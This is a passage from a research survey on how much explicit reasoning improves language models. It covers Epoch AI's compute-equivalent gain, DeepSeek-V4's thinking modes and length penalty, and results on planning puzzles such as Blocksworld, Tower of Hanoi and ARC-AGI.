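About a year after o1-preview appeared, Epoch AI asked how much more computation a developer would need for pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, to match the effect of reasoning. It called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. The method starts with one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fits an S-shaped curve $f$ that predicts a benchmark score from pre-training compute. If the non-reasoning model used compute $C$ and its reasoning counterpart scores $s$, the compute-equivalent gain is

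$$\frac{f^{-1}(s)}{C}$$

Suppose the reasoning model scores 75% and the curve reaches 75% at eight times the non-reasoning model's compute. The compute-equivalent gain is then 8.

Epoch AI estimated a gain of roughly 9 times for o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Its estimates across GPQA Diamond, the hardest MATH problems and a mock version of AIME ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. It compared GPT-4o with versions of o1 and o3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The training itself added relatively little compute, probably less than 20% by Epoch AI's estimate. Guo and colleagues put the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, excluding the base model.

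But a reasoning model saves computation only in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI used these models to estimate how much of the gain came from reasoning training and how much from longer thinking, and found that the two contributed roughly equally. If the total gain were 10 times, each would account for a factor of about 3. The split is uncertain, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking may have improved for unrelated reasons, and its longer answers may contain some reasoning.

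The pairings are partly guesswork too. OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1, for example, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much else changed between the two Claude models. The curves are also based on few data points and don't account for other improvements in pre-training, which could make the estimates too low. "Around 10 times" is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for three tests on which reasoning helps a lot.

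Epoch AI then compared the average scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark in its collection with suitable pairs. About 10% of these benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others showed a gain of more than 5 points. Reasoning therefore helped on a much wider range of tasks than Sprague and colleagues found for short chains. However, Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks tend to have definite, easily checked answers, and that reasoning models may do unusually well on such tasks.

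Reasoning brought little improvement on some benchmarks, including GeoBench, where a model guesses the latitude and longitude of a photograph, and Lech Mazur's Writing, which tests creative fiction. Epoch AI suggests that fiction is hard to evaluate and therefore hard to train on, and that GeoBench may depend on the ability to interpret images. As counterexamples, it notes that reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, which also involves images, and that four of them beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative open-ended answers, even though GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing.

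### Serial steps or checkable answers

Extended reasoning may help so much with mathematics because solutions take many steps, each dependent on the last. Another possible reason is that programs can check the answers, so developers can train models to reason well about mathematics. Estimates of how much a model would lose without deliberation depend on which explanation is right. If most of the gain comes from training, a developer might recover much of it by rewarding correct direct answers, but if the task needs serial computation, no amount of such training would be enough on long problems.

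An early 2025 essay from Epoch AI sets out the checkability explanation. It predicts that reasoning models will do best on "pure reasoning tasks", where the pre-training text contains a lot of relevant information and a program can easily verify solutions. A proof assistant, for instance, can check large numbers of formal proofs automatically. A robot arm may need several minutes to try loading a dishwasher once, so a model receives very little feedback. The essay also predicts slow progress in jobs such as video editing, where judging a single decision requires an expensive human opinion.

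We can't use mathematics to tell the explanations apart, because its problems have both many steps and checkable answers. Tasks with only one of these properties are more informative. The classification in this table is a rough judgement.

| Task | Many dependent steps | Cheap to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes | Yes | Large gain |
| Issues in real software | Yes | No, because tests run slowly | Small gain for R1 |
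| Locating a photograph | Probably few | Yes | Little gain |
| Creative fiction | Unclear | No | Little gain |

The software results support the checkability explanation, because R1 gained little on a task with many steps where training was slow. The results on locating photographs support the serial explanation, because reasoning models barely improved even though a program can instantly measure the distance between the guess and the true location. Developers had probably not trained on such photographs, which could explain the poor result, but this defence changes the checkability explanation from a claim about what a program can check to one about what developers have chosen to train on.

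The timing also favours the serial explanation. Short prompted chains of thought helped most with mathematics and symbolic tasks years before anyone trained a model like R1, so verifiable rewards can't have created the pattern and may only have amplified it. But the web contains far more worked solutions in mathematics than in most subjects, and models could have learned to reason well about mathematics from those.

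A more direct test would train one base model twice on the same questions with the same rewards, once with a chain of thought and once with direct answers only. If the direct version caught up, training would explain the gain. In experiments close to this design, Li and colleagues' transformers still couldn't compose permutations without a chain of thought after training, but training made Qwen3's direct forecasts of research success almost as good as its forecasts with reasoning. This difference fits the serial explanation, since comparing two research ideas probably doesn't take a long sequence of operations.

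Most plausibly, whether a chain of thought can help depends on how many of a task's steps rely on earlier ones, and how much it does help depends on the model's training. If so, gains on long software tasks should grow once developers find faster ways to check the work, while gains on recognising a place or choosing a phrase should stay small even with good rewards. Developers have begun to provide some of the evidence. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reported that researchers were extending R1's methods beyond mathematics and coding, and Epoch AI points to OpenAI's work on training models for tasks that are hard to verify.

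New training of this kind will raise scores whether or not the chain of thought itself is responsible. R1's score on AlpacaEval rose by 25 points, but DeepSeek didn't test R1 with its reasoning removed, so nobody can tell how much of that rise depended on the chain of thought. Comparing one model with thinking switched on and off, which DeepSeek's later V4 models allow, comes closer to measuring the effect of the reasoning itself.

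## DeepSeek-V4 with thinking switched on and off

R1 and V3 share a base model but differ in much of their later training. DeepSeek-V4, released as a preview in 2026, allows a closer comparison because the same weights run in three modes. The model writes no reasoning trace before its response in Non-think mode, reasons at length in High mode, and reasons even longer in Max mode. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives scores in all three modes for V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and for the smaller V4-Flash.

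### A length penalty for each mode

DeepSeek first trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, using GRPO as it had for R1. Each mode had its own context window (the maximum number of tokens the model can work with at once) and length penalty, which lowers the reward for a response as its trace gets longer. Max mode had a longer window and a lighter penalty than High. The company then trained a single model to imitate more than ten specialists. This model wrote its own responses, and training moved its next-token probabilities toward those of the relevant specialist. In Max mode, the prompt also includes an instruction to use maximum effort, with "no shortcuts permitted".

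DeepSeek trained the model to respond in non-think mode, which makes this mode a fairer baseline than Ma and colleagues' method of filling in a reasoning model's trace with one sentence.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later model, gives a formula for such a penalty. The user sets an effort level $b$ between 1 and 100, and during training a response with $\ell$ reasoning tokens loses

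$$\min\left\{C_{\max},\ k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

from its reward. Here $L$ is a reference length, $C_{\max}$ caps the deduction, $k_0$ is the penalty coefficient at the lowest effort level $b_{\min}$, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the coefficient falls as effort rises. Suppose that $L$ is 10,000 tokens and a correct answer earns 1. With a coefficient of 0.1, a correct answer earns 0.9 after 10,000 tokens of reasoning and 0.7 after 30,000. With a coefficient of 0.01 it earns 0.99 or 0.97, so length hardly matters. Training compares responses only with others at the same effort level.

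The best length is the point at which one more token costs as much reward as it is expected to bring in. If the chance of solving a problem rises by about $a e^{-\ell/s}$ for each further token, that point is

$$\ell^* = s \ln\frac{aL}{k_0} + \frac{s}{\tau}\,(b - b_{\min})$$

so reasoning gets longer in a straight line as effort rises, while each extra stretch of it adds less accuracy than the one before. The report offers this as a rough motivation for the formula, and actual lengths need not follow it exactly.

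### V4-Pro's scores

Four of the tests in the table cover mathematics. HMMT is the February 2026 round of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers, Apex is a set of exceptionally hard contest problems, and Apex Shortlist is an easier companion set. Humanity's Last Exam consists of difficult questions from experts in many subjects. The last two tests use inputs of about a million tokens. In MRCR, the model must find and reproduce a specific reply among several similar ones in a conversation, and in CorpusQA, it must answer questions about a collection of documents.

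The last two columns are calculated from the scores and compare Non-think with High. Those two modes used the same prompt for mathematics. In Max mode, V4-Pro got a different prompt that also asked for a rigorous proof of the answer.

| Test | Non-think | High | Max | Gain, Non-think to High | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apex Shortlist | 9.2% | 85.5% | 90.2% | 76.3 points | 84% |
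| HMMT 2026 | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 62.3 points | 91% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 35.3% | 88.0% | 89.8% | 52.7 points | 81% |
| MRCR | 44.7% | 83.3% | 83.5% | 38.6 points | 70% |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.8% | 89.8% | 93.5% | 33.0 points | 76% |
| Apex | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% | 27.0 points | 27% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.7% | 34.5% | 37.7% | 26.8 points | 29% |
| CorpusQA | 35.6% | 56.5% | 62.0% | 20.9 points | 32% |
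| GPQA Diamond | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% | 16.2 points | 60% |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.9% | 87.1% | 87.5% | 4.2 points | 25% |

Contest mathematics gained most, followed by contest programming, science questions and MMLU-Pro. R1's gains over V3 came in the same order, so the order doesn't depend on comparing two differently trained models. (On factual recall and software tasks, switching from Non-think to High added far fewer points than it did in mathematics.)

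The two measures rank GPQA Diamond and Apex most differently. GPQA Diamond ranks ninth of the ten tests by gain and sixth by share of errors removed. V4-Pro already answered 72.9% of its questions correctly in Non-think mode, so it could gain at most 27.1 points. Correcting for blind guessing among the four options would raise the gain from 16.2 to 21.6 points.

Apex moves the other way, from sixth to ninth. V4-Pro solved almost none of these problems in Non-think mode, so the gain and the share of errors removed are nearly equal. The share is low because most of the problems are too hard for V4-Pro even with thinking on. Thinking still matters on Apex, since V4-Pro failed in Non-think mode on practically every problem it solved in High mode.

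Dividing the gain by the High score, instead of by the Non-think error rate, gives the net fraction of its correct answers that V4-Pro would lose by switching from High to Non-think mode. The loss is 99% on Apex, 78% on Humanity's Last Exam, 66% on HMMT, 37% on LiveCodeBench, 18% on GPQA Diamond and 5% on MMLU-Pro. This is arguably the most useful of the three figures for estimating how much worse a model does without deliberation.

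Thinking helped least on MMLU-Pro, however the gain is measured. Part of the reason is that scores had little room to rise. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in DeepSeek's comparison, scored 91.0%, only 8 points above V4-Pro in Non-think mode, and thinking closed about half of that gap. Another reason is that many of the questions need no calculation, as Sprague and colleagues found with their equals-sign test.

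### Why long inputs need thinking

The large gain on MRCR is harder to predict from the earlier results. MRCR involves no mathematics, and short prompted chains brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, which also requires a model to find and combine pieces of information. The gain may arise because MRCR, which looks like simple retrieval, is a serial task. To reproduce the third of five poems on the same subject, for example, a model has to locate all the candidates, put them in order and pick the right one. A trace lets it note each candidate as it finds it, instead of having to settle on the right passage before it writes the first word. DeepSeek did not test this explanation.

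V4-Flash gained about as much as V4-Pro on MRCR, rising from 37.5% to 76.9%. On CorpusQA it gained twice as much, going from 15.5% to 59.3% and finishing slightly ahead of V4-Pro in High mode. A smaller model may depend more on written reasoning when it has to combine information from many documents, but two models are too few to show why the gains differed.

### How direct the Non-think answers are

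DeepSeek's prompt for the mathematics tests and Humanity's Last Exam asked the model to reason step by step in both Non-think and High modes, so V4-Pro's 31.7% on HMMT isn't a direct-answer score. The visible response could contain a full worked solution, as Lei and colleagues' results for V4-Flash suggest.

In Non-think mode, V4-Flash beat V4-Pro by 40.8% to 31.7% on HMMT and by 41.9% to 35.3% on IMOAnswerBench, although V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters and led on both tests in High mode. A likely reason is that V4-Flash writes out more of its working when it has no reasoning trace. If so, the Non-think score partly measures how much of its working a model writes out.

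In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) had ten open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters answer without reasoning first. The models scored between 1.4% and 8.4% on an earlier collection of February HMMT problems. V4-Pro is far larger and would probably do better with direct answers, but it still seems likely to score well below 31.7%. If it scored 10%, High mode's gain over a direct answer would be 84 points instead of 62.

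The same experiment gives an idea of the effect of prompt wording alone. Sin and colleagues told the models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. The justification comes too late to supply intermediate results, so only the instruction can affect the answer. Eight of the ten models improved on the February problems, but none by more than 3.2 points. Wording can therefore shift a direct score a little, but it can't account for gains of 30 points or more.

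On the knowledge and reasoning tests, DeepSeek also gave the modes different context windows: 8,000 tokens for Non-think, 128,000 for High and 384,000 for Max. The smaller window may have cut off some long solutions in Non-think mode. Enlarging it would not produce a cleaner baseline, though, because the model could then write even more steps in its visible response. (The two long-context tests can't have used the 8,000-token window, since their inputs are more than a hundred times longer.)

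DeepSeek ran these tests itself and has a commercial interest in high scores, but that interest matters more for comparisons with competitors than for comparisons between modes of its own model. The scores also come from a preview, which is a greater problem. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists V4-Pro in Max mode at 65.3% on Apex, compared with 38.3% in the earlier report, presumably because DeepSeek had updated the model in between. The GPQA Diamond score rose only from 90.1% to 92.4%. On the hardest mathematics, the gain from thinking is therefore a poor guide to later versions, but on science questions it is probably more stable.

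### Some reasoning and a great deal of it

Moving from High to Max added little on most tests. V4-Pro gained 1.2 points on HMMT, 1.0 on GPQA Diamond and 0.2 on MRCR, but 10.9 on Apex. The change of prompt could explain part of the Apex gain, but the proof prompt was only for V4-Pro, and V4-Flash's Apex score still rose by 13.9 points, from 19.1% to 33.0%. V4-Flash also rose from 72.1% to 85.7% on Apex Shortlist, eliminating almost half of its High-mode errors. Its MMLU-Pro score fell by 0.2 points.

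V4.1-Flash shows the same pattern over a finer scale. DeepSeek raised its effort setting from 25 to 100 and measured accuracy and response length on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge. Responses became 2.0 to 3.1 times as long, and average accuracy rose from 67.1% to 76.3%. Accuracy did not fall on any test. Apex accounted for more than half of the total improvement, rising from 25.3% to 65.6% as the average response grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens. Apex Shortlist gained 11.5 points, LiveCodeBench 2.6 and GPQA Diamond 1.3. At settings between 60 and 80, the model was nearly as accurate as at 100 and used less than half the tokens.

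Even the lowest of these settings, effort 25, involves much more reasoning than Non-think mode, with the model writing an average of 4,600 tokens per problem on AIME 2026. GPQA Diamond seems to need some reasoning, since High mode raised V4-Pro's score by 16 points, but not much more than the lowest setting provides. A comparison between two reasoning settings would therefore miss most of the benefit on that test. Scores on Apex problems keep improving with additional reasoning at lengths where scores on other tests have leveled off.

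### Six pairs on actuarial questions

Thinking seems to help much less in actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and pensions. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) compared six models with and without thinking on 100 multiple-choice questions, 46 of which require a calculation. Thinking raised scores by about 3.5 points on average, at roughly two and a half times the cost. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 13 points, from 85% to 98%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 2. Without Opus, the mean gain falls to about 1.6 points.

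These gains are surprisingly small, given that the prompt allowed only a single letter as the answer, a much stricter baseline than DeepSeek's. But several things could have hidden a larger effect. Google's Gemini 2.5 models reason by default, so the versions labelled as standard may have been thinking too. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also tested, had written the questions and the wrong options, so it may have recognised the right answers without working them out. Schmidt acknowledges that with only 100 questions, a difference of a few points could also be chance.

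The answer options probably helped too. Schmidt gave the models a separate set of 100 calculation questions without options and had another language model mark the answers. The strongest reasoning models scored about 85%, and strong models without reasoning scored about 70%. This comparison is between different models, and the prompt asked all of them to show some working. Still, the 15-point gap on these open-ended questions fits the V4 results better than a 3.5-point gap does, and it agrees with Raman and colleagues' finding that models draw on information in the options.

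### Recovering from mistakes

Neither DeepSeek nor Schmidt examined what the models did with the extra tokens. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families, at sizes between 3 and 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled the kinds of behaviour and error in each of 15,282 responses. Both types of model wrote out their reasoning, so the results concern longer or better chains of thought and don't cover direct answers.

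The clearest difference was in recovery, which Nyandwi and colleagues define as reaching the right answer despite at least one detected failure in the reasoning. On MATH-500, thinking models recovered in 40.8% of responses with such a failure, and ordinary models in 17.8%. On MMLU-Pro, the rates were 16.8% and 6.3%. This helps explain why gains are so large on long problems such as contest problems, where a solution can go wrong in many places and a model that can't go back will fail after one serious mistake.

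Thinking models also expressed doubt much more often, but doubt alone made little difference. To hold difficulty constant, the researchers sampled eight solutions from Qwen3-4B for each of 250 MATH-500 problems. In thinking mode, solutions in which the model corrected itself were 27 percentage points more likely to be right than other solutions to the same problem, while solutions that expressed uncertainty were only 1 point more likely to be right. The growing use of "wait" in R1-Zero's reasoning was therefore probably useful only where a correction followed. However, GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labelled the responses, which may have influenced what it counted as a correction or a failure.

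On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the ordinary models recovered in 24.5% of responses with a detected failure, compared with 11.1% for thinking models. The researchers suggest that quickly recognizing an argument's form is enough to answer many of these questions. Another possibility is that a longer trace gives a judge more chances to find a failure, so the two rates may cover different kinds of mistake.

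## Planning puzzles: Blocksworld, Tower of Hanoi and ARC-AGI

Planning puzzles are better suited than contest problems to measuring how the gain from reasoning changes as solutions get longer. An experimenter can lengthen a puzzle's solution by adding blocks or disks, and a program can check every move. Contest problems differ from one another in many ways at once, which makes the effect of length hard to isolate.

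### States, actions and a goal

A planning problem consists of a starting state $s_0$, a set of goal states $G$ and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which determine when it is legal, and effects, which change the state. A plan is a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with

$$s_i = \gamma(s_{i-1}, a_i) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n, \qquad s_n \in G$$

where $\gamma$ gives the state that results from an action and is undefined if the preconditions don't hold. A single illegal action makes the whole plan invalid.

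In Blocksworld, the standard example of a planning puzzle, a hand moves one block at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose C is on A, B is alone on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C.

| Move | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | C on A, B on the table |
| C to the table | A, B and C on the table |
| B onto C | B on C, A on the table |
| A onto B | A on B, B on C |

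The two parts of the goal interfere with each other. Putting B on C first buries A. If A is cleared and put on B first, it has to come off again before B can move. One way to find the right order is to search, trying a sequence of moves and going back if it fails. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, but ten have almost 59 million.

A solver can build a valid Blocksworld plan without searching by taking every tower apart and rebuilding from the bottom. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) points out that the resulting plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. If any valid plan counts, Blocksworld mainly tests whether a model can carry out a simple procedure while keeping track of the blocks. Finding the shortest plan is much harder in general.

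The answer to a planning puzzle is a sequence of moves, so a model that writes only the plan can use its earlier moves when it chooses the next one, an advantage that direct answers lack in arithmetic. But it has nowhere to record the state after each move, and it can't try one order of moves and then abandon it.

### Worked examples and taller towers

Stechly and colleagues tested how far worked examples help. In their simplest problems, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower of 3 to 20 blocks. The examples in the prompts showed only two or three blocks. The results table gives accuracy on 261 of these problems.

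| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Examples that check every action's preconditions | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Examples of taking towers apart and rebuilding | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Examples of building one tower from the table | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

Examples close to the test problems helped a great deal, but general advice hardly helped. Accuracy fell sharply as the towers grew, regardless of the prompt. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns in the examples and did not learn a general procedure.

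The table only partly supports this claim. Examples that show how to take towers apart and rebuild them apply to every Blocksworld problem, yet they raised GPT-4's accuracy by about 47 points and helped Claude 3 Opus more than narrower examples did. The drop in accuracy as towers get taller is better evidence, because the procedure is the same for 3 blocks as for 20.

*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that another reason prompted chains do badly at planning is that they encourage a model to follow one line of thought, when planning often requires it to explore several and backtrack. That can't explain failures at building a tower from blocks on the table, which needs no backtracking.

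Chains of thought generalised much better on the coin-flip task. With worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes on up to four flips and stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps. In that task, the model has to track only one fact, which it can restate after each flip. In Blocksworld, it has to find the next block in the goal and keep track of all the others.

### o1 and the disguised blocks

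The first reasoning models did far better. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) used 600 problems from PlanBench, a set of planning tests, with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. They also used Mystery Blocksworld, a version with the same logic described in unrelated words. The prompts for these scores contained no solved examples.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
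|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The difference between models with and without reasoning training is clearer on the disguised problems than on the ordinary ones. Models without it solved up to 63% of the ordinary problems but almost none of the disguised ones, so they must have relied heavily on familiar words. Adding a translation back into ordinary Blocksworld terms raised GPT-4's score only to 10%. o1-mini scored lower than LLaMA on ordinary problems but far higher on disguised ones, which suggests that its reasoning helped it apply unfamiliar rules. o1-preview solved 37.3% even when random strings replaced the words.

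o1-preview was less accurate on longer plans. On 110 ordinary problems with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, it scored 23.6%, and most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. It was also poor at recognising impossible goals. Valmeekam and colleagues altered 100 problems so that no plan could solve them, and the model identified only 27 as unsolvable and wrote a complete plan for 54.

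### Three ranges of difficulty

Apple researchers examined the effect of length more systematically. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move a stack of $n$ disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.
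- **Checker Jumping.** Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers along a line with one empty space, which takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- **River Crossing.** Take $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- **Blocks World.** Rearrange two stacks of blocks into one.

Each model got 25 attempts at every puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked the moves. On the smallest puzzles, the non-thinking models were at least as accurate as the thinking models and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped substantially on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model, though the thinking models could solve somewhat larger puzzles before this happened.

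Reasoning still helped on medium-sized puzzles when Shojaee and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens, a control that most comparisons lack. The non-thinking models could use their tokens for more attempts, and the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is the most generous way to score parallel attempts, because it assumes a perfect method of selecting the right answer. The non-thinking models caught up on MATH-500 but not on medium-sized puzzles, so some of the benefit of reasoning on these puzzles depends on doing the computation in sequence.

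Near the collapse, the thinking models wrote shorter traces even though the puzzles were harder and most of the token budget was unused. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues take these results as signs of a fundamental limit on reasoning models. For Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm lists exactly which disks to move, so the result suggests that the models had trouble executing steps. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence of this, because the algorithm tries every legal move and backtracks, so the model still has to do all of the search.

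### Output limits and impossible crossings

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the collapse on the experiment's design. One objection is that River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs are unsolvable because the boat holds only three people. This is correct, and the revised version of the Apple paper leaves those puzzles out. The remaining River Crossing results are still poor. The puzzle with three pairs takes only 11 crossings, but Claude typically made its first illegal move around the fourth.

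Lawsen's second objection concerns the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit rules out complete solutions for more than 12 or 13 disks. But accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, which take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models choose to stop early to avoid making the answer too long, citing outputs that state this reason. That may explain some failures, but the simulator also found illegal moves well before the answers ended. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50.

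Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely. The program is much shorter than the full solution, which has 32,767 moves. But it is a standard exercise in programming courses, so reproducing it doesn't show that a model can carry out the moves.

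Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) later tested the output-limit explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't fully explain the failures.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got very different results on River Crossing, where they used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which can require 200 moves, but the hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. The smaller boat allows far fewer safe ways to cross, so most sequences of moves lead to a dead end. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when puzzles differ in how much search they need.

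### Newer models on longer plans

Reasoning models have since solved much longer planning problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They compared language models, which had no tools, with classical planners, programs built to search for plans. They also disguised every problem by replacing its names with random strings.

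| System | Solved, ordinary | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 scored 51 points higher than GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, on the ordinary problems and 42 points higher on the disguised ones. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to training for reasoning, though the models differ in other ways too. Several of the plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 for a problem about controlling lifts. The disguised problems also took more reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all of its 65,536 reasoning tokens on them.

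Some models now solve the small PlanBench problems easily. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of problems across four of the paper's tests, including Mystery Blocksworld.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems that required digging out particular blocks and stacking them. When the model succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, so a 500-step plan would take about 23,500. The constant rate suggests that it worked through the problem one step at a time, and summaries of its reasoning show it listing the blocks to remove from each tower. It failed abruptly on problems beyond a certain size, mostly in attempts that had already used many tokens.

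In the problem set with increasing numbers of target blocks, Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58% of the problems and found a shortest plan for only 21%, although Bohnet and colleagues emphasise that the plans were as short as possible. Most of the problems split into separate towers that a solver can clear one by one, so they test whether a model can carry out many steps more than whether it can search for a plan.

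### Short solutions that are hard to find

In ARC-AGI, unlike in Blocksworld and Tower of Hanoi, the solver has to work out the rule. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes the tasks as unique, so that nobody can memorise the answers. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average for a task in the original set, ARC-AGI-1, and about 300 seconds for one in ARC-AGI-2.

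*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two reasoning steps, yet AI systems scored below 20% until 2024. The survey also found that the set was vulnerable to brute-force search, in which a program tries huge numbers of candidate rules. This fits the view that the difficulty lies in finding the rule rather than applying it. Solving these tasks can take far more steps than the answer itself contains.

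With limited computing resources, the best system in the 2024 competition scored 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and the best in the 2025 competition scored 24.0% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-1 is now nearly solved. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on it (*Claude Opus 5*). The 2025 result on ARC-AGI-2 is a poor guide to how well frontier models do on it in late 2026.

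The foundation has since added ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments. Its September 2026 report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the model's score as 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Since the model was the same, the gap shows how much a score can depend on how a system handles its earlier work. None of these ARC-AGI results compares a model's reasoning with its direct answers, so they are much weaker evidence of how much reasoning helps than the Blocksworld and Hanoi results.

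### How the gain changes with the number of steps

The same simple calculation that may explain why only large models first seemed to benefit from chains of thought also reproduces most of the pattern here. If each of a plan's $n$ steps has an independent probability of being right, $p_d$ in a direct answer and $p_r$ with reasoning, the gain is

$$p_r^{\,n} - p_d^{\,n}$$

The table applies this to Tower of Hanoi, with invented probabilities of 95% and 99%.

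| Disks | Moves | Direct | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| 3 | 7 | 70% | 93% | 23 points |
| 5 | 31 | 20% | 73% | 53 points |
| 7 | 127 | 0% | 28% | 28 points |
| 8 | 255 | 0% | 8% | 8 points |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The gain from reasoning peaks at about 40 moves. It is small for short plans because both methods succeed, and it disappears for very long ones because both fail. Accuracy can therefore collapse suddenly without a sudden change in how the model reasons. Small improvements in reliability also let the model complete much longer plans before accuracy collapses. If reasoning made each step 99.9% reliable, accuracy with eight disks would rise from 8% to 77%. This may be why newer models can complete plans far longer than those o1-preview failed on.

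The calculation is too simple at both ends. It predicts a small gain on the easiest puzzles, where Shojaee and colleagues sometimes found a loss. They observed that Claude often found the right solution early in its trace and then went on to explore wrong ones. (On some logic puzzles, accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer.)

On long plans, errors don't occur at a constant rate. Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, although the procedure is the same. Removing the randomness from sampling by always choosing the most probable token did not prevent R1's collapse.

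Single steps can also become harder as a problem gets deeper. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, had models reconstruct a logical formula one term at a time. They gave the model the correct earlier terms, so mistakes could not accumulate, but it had to use all of them to find the next. Accuracy on that single step collapsed as the formula grew, in both small and frontier models. Letting the models write and run code largely prevented this.

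For a given puzzle and model, the gain from step-by-step reasoning rises with the number of steps that depend on earlier ones, peaks, and then falls back to zero. As models become more reliable, the peak moves toward longer plans. A test with a fixed number of steps can therefore show a small gain because it is too easy or because it is too hard. It may also show a large gain for one generation of models and almost none for the next.

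## Factual recall on SimpleQA and FRAMES

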